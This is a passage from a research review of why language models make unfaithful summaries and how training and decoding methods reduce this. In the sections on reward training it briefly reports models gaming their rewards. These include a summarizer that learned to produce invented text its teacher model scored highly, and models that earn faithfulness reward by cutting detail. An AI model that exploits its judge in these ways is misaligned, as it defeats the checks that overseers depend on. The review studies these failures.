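*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 with an ordinary prompt and with eight more elaborate methods, along with three reasoning models, on 100 documents from each of eight datasets. The methods that first divided the document or planned the summary reworded the source most and had the lowest faithfulness scores. The ordinary prompt was among the methods that reworded least. The reasoning models also stayed fairly close to the source and scored well.

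This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The faithfulness score in that comparison came from SummaC, whose sentence-by-sentence method favors copied text. The methods also differed in more than wording. Dividing a document into pieces, for example, can separate a rule from its exceptions.

One of their examples shows how a condition gets lost. A guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks says that sticks for cooking are best at 2–3 inches, while those to be eaten raw can be a little longer. The method that summarized the guide in parts gave 2–3 inches as the length for all of them. The ordinary prompt and GPT-5 both kept the distinction. The original sentence takes 26 words to state both cases, while "2–3 inches long" takes three. The human-written reference summary also lost the distinction, so the pressure to be brief affects people as well as models.

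Shortening isn't necessary for this kind of error, though. Belem and colleagues found frequent changes in certainty even when models only paraphrased single sentences.

If copying makes summaries more faithful, a new system can seem to have improved when it only copies more. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) measured how faithful a control system was at different levels of copying, then compared each new system with the control at the same level. Suppose an old system copies half its words and 80% of its summaries are faithful, while a new one copies 70% of its words and 88% are faithful. If the control also reaches 88% when it copies 70%, the extra copying accounts for all of the new system's improvement.

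By this test, neither standard training nor the methods then proposed for improving faithfulness consistently beat the control. However, Ladhak and colleagues built a system that chose among candidate summaries and was more faithful than the control at the same level of copying. The same test would be useful for newer models, because GPT-5's high faithfulness scores in Yuan and Zhang's comparison may come partly from staying close to the source's wording.

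Rewording explains why a detail might end up in the wrong place, but not why a model adds one that isn't in the source. It also doesn't fully explain why most models in that study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, since careless paraphrasing should produce both kinds of mistake.

### Training on people's preferences

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgments about which of several answers is better. Raters may prefer complete, fluent and confident answers, especially if checking them against a long document is tedious. Training would then reward the model for adding helpful details that nobody checked, or for writing "is" where the source says "may be". This would explain errors that lean toward unsupported additions and too much certainty.

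The most direct support comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which found that an assertive tone affected how many factual errors raters noticed. It also offered what it called preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. The study looked at model outputs in general, so it does not establish that such training makes summaries less faithful to their documents.

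Other evidence shows only that the mechanism is possible. The study of averaging bias found that people do pass summaries with small errors, and training can't penalize errors that raters miss. Replacing the raters with a model may not help. In Yuan and Zhang's study, an LLM judge gave five systems faithfulness scores from 4.96 to 4.99 out of 5, while people's scores ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. A model trained on such a judge's faithfulness scores would learn little from them.

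Some evidence also goes against a simple version of this explanation. The model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which people strongly preferred in 2019, mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Its raters had apparently relied on simple cues, which in that case favored copying. People don't always prefer confident wording, either. In the survey by Peters and colleagues, most respondents chose "This study suggests" over a bare statement that a treatment works.

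Complete answers aren't necessarily less faithful. Of the five systems that people rated for Yuan and Zhang, GPT-5 scored 4.48 for completeness and 4.42 for faithfulness, while a method that first extracted important sentences scored 2.77 and 3.98. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to have a model summarize the same documents before and after that training and compare the number of errors. Without that comparison, preference training is a plausible but unproven cause of overconfident summaries.

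### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model can infer something the source doesn't support at each step it writes out. Vectara's leaderboard couldn't show whether reasoning caused some reasoning models' high hallucination rates, but in 2025 the company examined the question directly, using two models from the same developer.

On the older set of articles, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. In Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, researchers put R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and told V3 to use it to write the summary. V3's rate fell slightly, to 3.3%, although it should have risen if the reasoning contained the errors. When they instead told V3 to think step by step, its rate fell to 1.5%.

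They then picked 50 articles for which Vectara's classifier, HHEM, had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people checked both summaries of each article:

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Only benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Nearly all of the difference came from benign additions. An article about the program *Weekly Idol* named its two hosts, and R1 added that the show was South Korean. R1 also described plants from a "grow house" as cannabis, and a disease with over 150,000 cases by March 14 as COVID-19. Compression can't explain the first addition, because R1's summary was longer than the article. The additions look more like R1 filling gaps with learned knowledge.

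Because the researchers chose articles on which HHEM had separated the two models, 46 out of 50 is not R1's general error rate. In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, three pairs of LLM judges gave R1 a rate only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points higher than V3's. The 50 articles help explain this small difference, since LLM judges with simple prompts missed most of R1's benign additions in them, which would reduce the gap they measured. The choice of judge even changed the order of two OpenAI models. HHEM gave the reasoning model o1 a higher rate than GPT-4o, but all three pairs of LLM judges gave it a lower one.

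Vectara concludes that reasoning is probably not the main cause and that R1 "overhelps", perhaps because of how DeepSeek trained it. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that R1's written reasoning did not mislead V3. Training a model to reason could still change how it writes its final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models made more unsupported statements in their reasoning than in their answers, so an unsupported statement in the reasoning doesn't always reach the answer.

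A better test varies the amount of reasoning within one model, as Yuan and Zhang did with GPT-5 on how-to guides, scientific papers and tables. As they raised the reasoning setting from minimal to high, its faithfulness scores fell, while its similarity to the reference summaries stayed about the same. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash three reasoning budgets, with less consistent results. The table gives its scores out of 100 on two automatic measures of faithfulness.

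| Documents and measure | No reasoning | Budget of 256 tokens | Budget of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, AlignScore | 49.2 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| News, SummaC | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Scientific papers, AlignScore | 87.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
| Scientific papers, SummaC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 53.2 |

For scientific papers, the largest reasoning budget scored worst on one measure and best on the other. At least one measure must be unreliable here, so we can't tell from these figures whether more reasoning helps.

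Two studies from 2026 switched reasoning on and off in newer models, though neither used summaries. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about small simulated worlds containing objects, doors, fire and floods. The models received descriptions of what was in view, and software checked their answers. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Type of question | Claude Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on |
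|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is in view | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Remembering earlier views | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Predicting what an action causes | 20.1 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| All questions | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

With reasoning on, both models misread less often but made more mistakes about consequences. If the same held for documents, reasoning would reduce misread names and numbers but increase unsupported conclusions, and a single hallucination rate could hide both changes.

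*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models with questions about features added to the game *Minecraft* after the date of the available documentation, so a model should have admitted that it didn't know the answer. Without documents, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit this, and none more likely. Many instead denied that the feature existed. When models received passages from the game's wiki, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

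In one such case, a user asked how much protection copper horse armor gives. The passages listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, concluded that copper armor was not a recognized item and gave no protection, but the game had since added it. A model would make the same mistake if it summarized a report that doesn't mention side effects by saying there were none.

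### Which causes fit which errors

| Error | Best-supported cause | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail, such as "South Korean" | Learned knowledge fills a gap in the source | It doesn't explain why R1 adds so much more than V3 |
| Familiar fact in place of the source's fact | Learned knowledge outweighs the text | The controlled tests used questions, not summaries |
| Misused detail, such as a promise applied to the wrong region | Rewording joins the wrong pieces | Studies rarely vary rewording alone |
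| Lost qualifier | Rewording, often with pressure to be brief | It doesn't explain why certainty rises more often than it falls |
| Silence in the source reported as a denial | An unsupported inference, sometimes during reasoning | With documents supplied, the effect of reasoning varies by model |

Preference training isn't in the table because no error is clear evidence of it. It might explain both the additions and the rise in certainty, but learned expectations could produce the same errors. For example, text about medicine and science often states results without a "may", so a model trained on a lot of it may assign a higher probability to the unhedged claim.

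The causes can also combine in one sentence. The notification "Netanyahu arrested" had to be very short, which favored leaving out the warrant, and "arrested" often follows a name in headlines. To test which mattered more, a researcher could allow the summary more words, or replace Netanyahu with an unknown person, and see which change brought back the mention of the warrant.

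## Which training methods have been tried, and what did they achieve?

Researchers have tried to train models to be more faithful by deleting bad examples from the training data, showing models corrupted summaries to avoid, rewarding supported statements, and training on pairs of better and worse summaries. Most of these methods lowered the measured error rate. But a model can lower its error rate by writing less or copying more. In some experiments, the software that guided the training also scored the results. The largest model in these experiments had 11 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show how well the methods work on the largest commercial models.

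### Removing bad examples

Early news summarizers learned to invent details by training on faulty reference summaries, and the simplest remedy is to delete those references. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used software to find every name in a reference and check whether it appeared in the article. They accepted partial matches, such as "Obama" for "Barack Obama", and discarded any reference sentence containing a name that the article lacked. Because XSum's references have only one sentence, this removed whole training pairs and shrank the dataset by a third, from 203,540 pairs to 135,155.

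They then trained BART on both the full dataset and the filtered one. With the filtered data, the share of names in its summaries that also appeared in the article rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1 barely changed. In one example, BART trained on the full dataset compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with "those in the UK", although the article never mentioned the UK. After training on the filtered data, it wrote that the desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA. This avoids the invented comparison but leaves out where the study took place.

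The filter ignores dates and numbers, so it wouldn't catch the "2016" in the journalist's summary of the Goldsmith story. It also accepts a sentence that has the right names but misstates the relationship between them. The score for the finished summaries misses the same errors because it uses the same check.

A stricter filter keeps only the references that an entailment classifier accepts. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline for their own method in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The filter removed 40% of XSum's training pairs, but human raters judged only 31.3% of summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Filtering also leaves very little data for some languages. *mFACE* (2022) describes such a filter for 45 languages, and in all but three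 the classifier accepted fewer than half of the training summaries. For Scottish Gaelic, only 557 of 1,313 pairs remained.

Loss truncation needs no separate check. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, noticed that invented facts are hard for models to predict. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news text with headlines, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline said that Microsoft had released software on "Thursday", but the text gave no day. A model's loss on a headline is the negative log-probability it assigns to that headline. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with missing facts and 20.5 for those the text fully supported.

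Their method first trains on all the data, so that the model learns to write headlines. It then skips the fraction $c$ of examples with the highest loss. For a batch $B$ of training pairs $(x_i, y^*_i)$, the model minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[\ell_i\le q],\qquad \ell_i=-\log p(y^*_i\mid x_i),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a threshold that a fraction $1-c$ of recent losses fall below.

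Kang and Hashimoto set $c$ to 0.6. If about 35% of the headlines contained unsupported facts, the method must have skipped many sound headlines too. Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each new headline came from the article. The average was 3.79 with loss truncation, 3.63 for the human-written headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model with its best decoding method. The 3.79 doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because it also depended on a selection step. The software generated many headlines and picked one from the tenth with the highest probability under the model. Selection also made the headlines much less varied, lowering a diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12.

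On XSum, loss truncation achieved little. Cao and colleagues found that skipping 70% of the training examples reduced the share of names, dates and numbers in the summaries that did not appear in the article from 42.0% to 40.6%.

### Training against corrupted summaries

Filtered training data contains no summaries labelled as unfaithful. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) trained a model on both faithful and unfaithful summaries, labelled as such. For each article, the faithful summaries were the reference and a copy of it machine-translated into German and back. They created the unfaithful ones using four methods. The table shows how each method changed a reference summary about a "rare" short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire.

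| How they made the bad summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace a name with another of the same kind from the article | The owl was found in Bettisfield |
| Blank out a name and have BART fill the gap without seeing the article | The owl was found in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Cut the reference off before a name and have a summarizer finish it | The owl was found in Nottinghamshire |
| Use a summarizer's own output when it gave a name or number a low probability | A golden owl was found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

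The last method works because text to which the model gives a low probability is often invented. In one summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART gave a probability of only 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", an invented opponent. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne", which was also missing from the article but correct.

During training, the model represents each summary $i$ as a vector $h_i$. For two good summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article, CLIFF adds this term to the usual loss for imitating the reference:

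$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)}}.$$

Here sim measures the similarity of two vectors, and the sum covers all the other summaries of the article, good and bad. The term is small when the good summaries have similar vectors and the bad ones have vectors unlike those of the good ones. Training with this term is called contrastive training.

Human judges compared BART's summaries of 100 XSum articles with and without CLIFF training. When the bad examples used in training were low-confidence outputs, the CLIFF summary was more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. It was less informative in 13.0% and more informative in 8.7%. However, when Roit and colleagues later asked raters whether CLIFF's XSum summaries were fully supported, only 28.3% of the answers were yes.

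### Rewarding supported summaries

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own summaries, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Roit and colleagues used an entailment classifier for the score. Because the classifier needs only the article and the new summary, faulty references can't mislead it. The total reward for a summary $y$ of an article $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

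where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting from the original model. It grows when the trained model favors a summary that the original would have considered unlikely. Without it, the model could earn a high reward by copying a sentence or writing almost nothing. Roit and colleagues tested a weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) and a strong one ($\alpha=0.2$) on XSum, with different sampling temperatures. For the human ratings, three people judged summaries of each of 100 articles.

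| Measure | Original model | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the reward's classifier (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Supported, according to human raters (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of the summary's tokens found in the article (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |

The classifier's scores were far too high, but with the weak penalty, human raters found about the same gain as the classifier did, so the improvement was real. Raters also judged that the summaries captured the main points more often, despite being shorter.

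Part of the gain came from making summaries less detailed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had made a detail vaguer, for example by writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida. The smallest model they trained cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

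Training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect. Under the weak penalty, most raters still judged 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of those, the problem was a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them.

A strict entailment reward also discourages true additions, such as Mr Juncker's first name and title. Cao and colleagues designed a reward that spares them. Their classifier compares how probable a name is given only the rest of the summary with how probable it is given the article as well. It learned from hand-labelled examples that false additions tend to have low probability in both cases. Training then goes through the reference summaries word by word, with the reward

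$$R_t=\begin{cases}-r & \text{if the word belongs to a name classed as false}\\ p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability from an ordinary summarizer. "Name" here includes dates and numbers.

With $r=2$, the share of names in the summaries that did not appear in the article fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share that were true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The second result is weak evidence because the same classifier labeled which additions were true. The score on a separate automatic faithfulness check also improved, from 34.6 to 37.3, but no human raters judged the new summaries.

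### Faithfulness without losing other skills

General models also have to write stories, answer questions and follow instructions, and training for faithfulness can damage those abilities. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, a study from Huawei, tried to avoid this with small Qwen models. They first trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to mark unsupported passages, using human labels from RAGTruth. It then supplied the reward for each new answer:

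$$R=\begin{cases}1+W & \text{if it marks nothing}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\text{length of marked text}}{\text{length of answer}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$W$ is a score for writing quality. If the reward model marks even one phrase, good writing earns nothing.

For each prompt, the model in training writes several answers. The software compares each reward $R_k$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

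Training makes answers with a positive $A_k$ more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Creative writing made up 95% of the prompts at the start and gradually fell to 5%, as summaries and questions about documents replaced it.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The hallucination rate is the percentage of 831 summaries of articles from Vectara's dataset in which the reward model marked at least one hallucination. The other two columns are scores on a general benchmark, where higher is better.

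| Training | Hallucination rate (%) | Creative writing | Difficult general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Reward for faithfulness only | 0.7 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Reward for writing only | 24.3 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training for faithfulness alone gave the lowest hallucination rate, but it roughly halved the other two scores and made the summaries shorter. The reward favors short summaries because a one-line answer with nothing marked earns the full point for faithfulness. HARPO had a hallucination rate nearly as low and improved the other two scores.

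The hallucination rate more than tripled when training rewarded only writing quality. This supports the suspicion that training on people's general preferences can make summaries less faithful, though the training prompts were all for creative writing. The summaries also kept getting longer during training.

Much of HARPO's success depended on the order of the training data. When Yu and colleagues mixed document prompts and creative writing prompts at random, the hallucination rate was 4.1%. When they started with documents and ended with creative writing, it was 9.6%, higher than before training. They ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

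The main weakness is that the reward model was also the judge. On human-labeled RAGTruth summaries, the reward model caught only 61% of those with unsupported content. HARPO may therefore have removed the errors that this model can detect and left many of the others. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the study has no human ratings of the summaries. The hallucination rate also fell from 3.3% to 1.0% on a question-answering dataset that they had not used for training, but the same model judged those answers.

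Models do learn to exploit such judges. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a summarizer of recordings that learned from a larger "teacher" model. The summarizer sometimes produced repetitive or invented text that the teacher scored highly.

Other recent work changes what earns the reward:

- *MaxIM* (2026) concerns summaries that a model keeps updating as it works on a task. If the reward depends only on how useful the summary is, the model can earn it by inventing plausible text that happens to predict the right result. The proposed remedy adds a term for how much information the summary shares with its source.
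- *EAGER* (2026), a method for extracting events from text, rewards the share of extracted phrases that appear word for word in the input. This rule is hard to fool, but it would penalize every paraphrase in an abstractive summary.
- *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* reports that rewarding small reasoning models only for correct final answers increased the unsupported statements in their reasoning, even when the answers were right. Scoring each step of the reasoning helped on questions about supplied documents, but the paper does not establish that it helps with long-form writing.

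### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better ($y^+$) and one worse ($y^-$), and needs no reward model during training. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the standard loss, which for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

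Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to changes. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model toward the better answer relative to the worse one. It starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta=1$. Because the loss depends only on the relative shift, it can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the worse one drops by a larger factor.

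In preference training, what the model learns depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) points out that people may prefer the less factual answer, and adds factuality labels to correct for this. Researchers can instead build pairs of summaries that differ mainly in faithfulness.

One way to train a model to prefer faithful summaries is to show it good summaries alongside damaged copies. In *TrueBrief* (2026), software changes names in the reference summary, or a Llama model rewrites a sentence to include baseless information. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to prefer the reference over the damaged copy. This clearly helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank as models grew.

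This approach assumes that the references are sound. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, avoided that assumption by using the model's own output. They had the model write two very similar summaries of each document and scored both with two automatic measures of faithfulness. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs that the two measures ranked differently.

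Similar pairs worked best, probably because the model couldn't improve its score by changing its style. BART's faithfulness score on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6 with pairs that were about 94% similar, but only to 72.0 with pairs that were 35% similar.

The next table gives the best results on XSum. The faithfulness score is AlignScore, which was not used to choose the pairs. For the last column, GPT-4o mini compared the overall quality of 500 summaries from before and after training.

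| Model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | New summary preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0 |

Training raised BART only to about the level Llama had without extra training. The two newer models gained little, and the judge preferred the summaries they wrote before training. According to Ye and colleagues, the trained models reduced the risk of error by leaving out details. Some of those details were unnecessary, so the judge's preference doesn't prove that the new summaries were worse. But for a model that already scores well, a gain of one or two points may not justify the loss of content.

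Ye and colleagues also measured how training on people's overall preferences affected the faithfulness of Reddit post summaries. The score fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART and from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J, but only from 91.4 to 90.2 for Llama. This is closer to the before-and-after comparison needed to show that preference training causes unfaithful summaries. However, another automatic measure rose slightly for GPT-J, and Roit and colleagues found that an earlier model trained on human preferences was about as faithful on Reddit posts as their own model trained on references. The harm seems to depend on the model and the preferences used. None of these comparisons used human judgments of faithfulness.

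### Preference training for clinical summaries

The best human evaluation of a recent method comes from medicine. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had models turn a summary of a patient's hospital stay into discharge instructions. They built the training pairs in three steps:

1. The model writes the instructions.
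2. A detector flags unsupported statements. One detector links medical terms in the instructions and the source to standard vocabularies, and another is a language model prompted with a list of error types.
3. The model revises the flagged parts, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing or reaches a limit.

In each training pair, the final version is the preferred answer and the first draft is the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, the model writes its instructions in a single pass, without the detector.

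Clinicians who did not know which system had written each text counted the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, two clinicians checked every text and resolved their disagreements.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' own instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training cut the total number of errors by about half, entirely by reducing unsupported additions. The number of contradictions did not change, so a doctor would still have to look for statements that reverse or misreport the record.

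Nothing suggests that the model achieved this by leaving out important information. Clinicians rated the relevance of its instructions at 3.90 out of 5, up from 3.23, and their coherence also improved. However, Seethakantha and colleagues give no average lengths, so the instructions may still have become shorter.

Fine-tuning on the clinicians' own instructions nearly doubled the errors, probably because the clinicians knew the patient and could include facts that the supplied text lacked. XSum had the same problem.

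The clinicians appear to have rated only 20 texts per system, so the drop from 29 errors to 15 is barely larger than chance could explain. The table also shows the better of the two detectors for preference training, which may exaggerate the benefit.

Choosing a different model might have worked just as well as training. Without extra training, Google's small Gemma 3 4B also made 15 errors, and preference training reduced that only to 13. A single clinician counted Gemma's errors, so the comparison with Llama is rough. GPT-5 made 36 errors with a simple prompt, so a larger, more capable model does not necessarily make fewer. Before training a model for faithfulness, a hospital could test several existing models on its own records.

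## What helps at the time of writing, without retraining the model?

People who use a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions and settings and check what it writes. With an open model, software can also change how the model picks each word. Instructions are easy to add and help a little. The best controlled results so far come from checking each output against the source and replacing only what fails, though most of these results are for short answers rather than summaries.

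### Instructions

The simplest instruction tells the model to use only the supplied passage. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models answered short questions about ordinary passages and about altered ones whose answers differed from those in the models' training data. On the altered passages, the instruction raised the average score from 60.3 to 62.5 out of 100. It made no difference on ordinary passages and added only 3% to the tokens processed. Larger models may benefit more, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained 4.5 points on average across both kinds of passage.

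The evidence on summaries is less direct. Liu and colleagues compared human and machine summaries, using prompts that banned information from outside the source for four of the five datasets. The human summaries were still more faithful, whether the prompts were more or less specific. A vague request can even make summaries worse. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy, they got more overgeneralized science summaries.

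In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) tried repeating one or two key sentences of an abstract, with randomly chosen sentences as a control. They conclude that prompts can affect hallucinations, but their pilot used only eight abstracts.

A prompt can also give the model permission to decline, but in the multi-document test by Belem and colleagues, models often wrote a summary anyway. No study seems to have run the same summarization test with and without this permission, which would be needed to measure how much it helps.

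The same gap exists for requests to support each claim with a quotation. Quotations should at least make checking easier, because software can search the source for the exact words. If the words aren't there, the model has invented or altered the quotation, but a claim may still go beyond an exact quotation. Extra steps before writing can also do harm, as Asgari and colleagues found when they had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before it wrote clinical notes.

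### Temperature

A lower temperature makes the model pick the most likely token more often. If the odds of the right token against a wrong one are $o$ at temperature 1, they become $o^{1/T}$ at temperature $T$. In the example of the village that celebrates Christmas early, the odds were 20 to 1 for the correct date. At a temperature of 0.5 they would be 400 to 1, and the risk of writing "December 25" would fall from about 5% to 0.25%. But if the odds are 2 to 1 for the wrong date, the same change makes them 4 to 1, and at temperature 0 the model always writes the wrong date.

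In tests, low temperatures did not consistently help. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models at four temperatures on questions about artificial documents. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases. But for most models, higher temperatures reduced fabrication, which Roig measured with questions about things the documents did not mention. Models also got stuck in endless repetition more often at temperature 0, in the worst case 48 times as often as at 1.0.

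The choice of model affected accuracy far more than temperature did. In six models that Roig examined closely, overall accuracy varied by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points across temperatures, while the best and worst results in the study were 72 points apart. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly constant scores across temperatures for most models. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 at temperature 0 to 0.47 at 1.0.

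### Changing the scores of words

Context-aware decoding changes the scores of the possible next tokens to favor the source over what the model remembers from training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compute the scores twice at each step, once with the source in the prompt and once without it, and combine them:

$$\text{adjusted score} = (1+a)\times\text{score with the source} - a\times\text{score without it}.$$

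The setting $a$ controls the strength of the adjustment. At 0 nothing changes, and Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries. Suppose that the model has to choose between a word from the source and a word it remembers:

| Word | Score with the source | Score without it | Adjusted score ($a=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Remembered | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.3 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.20 |

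Even with the source in the prompt, the remembered word scored higher than the source's word, but after the adjustment the source's word scores higher. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the source's word at temperature 1 would rise from 43% to 63%, so a model sampling from these probabilities would still write the remembered word 37% of the time. With $a=1$, the probability of the source's word would rise to 80%.

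In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an article reports the death of the Irish actor Lally. Without the adjustment, the model's summary calls him a "Westminister actor" and gives his age as 82, neither of which is in the article. With the adjustment, the summary describes him as best known for two television series that the article names. An automatic factuality score rose for all eight models on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail.

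These models are old, but Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, repeated the test with a newer 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The share of summary sentences that a classifier judged supported rose from 66.7% to 70.1% on XSum and from 71.7% to 75.5% on CNN/DailyMail. Writing took 8 to 10 times as long in their setup. Lee and colleagues measured only 18% more tokens, because their answers were short and the second prompt left out the passage.

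Context-aware decoding can cause errors when the source and the model's memory agree. Suppose the right word scores 3.0 both with and without the source, while a wrong word scores 2.4 with it and 0.6 without. The method leaves the right word at 3.0 but raises the wrong one to 3.3, so the wrong word now scores higher. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports a real case, in which a passage says that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model was asked who played Dumbledore after that. It answered correctly with ordinary decoding but named Richard Harris, the first actor, with context-aware decoding.

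Context-aware decoding made three open models less accurate on passages that restated the correct answer. As graded by an LLM, accuracy fell from 90% to 76% for the smaller Llama model, from 93% to 68% for the larger one, and from 88% to 79% for a Mistral model. On TofuEval's dialogue summaries, an automatic faithfulness score rose by two to three points for the Llama models but fell by four for the Mistral model.

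Correct inferences are at risk for the same reason. When a source says that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, a model may write "Masters" partly because of what it learned about him in training, and the adjustment penalizes words that were already likely without the source. Harary and colleagues found almost no loss of fluency, although the adjustment could cause some, since it raises the scores of words from the source but not of words that only the grammar requires.

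Zhang and colleagues' *Context-Fidelity Boosting* adds a bonus to the score of every token that occurs in the source. The bonus comes in three versions:

- The static version uses the same bonus for every document.
- The context-aware version sets a larger bonus when the source changes the model's predictions more.
- The token-aware version also gives more of the bonus to tokens that seem relevant at that point in the text.

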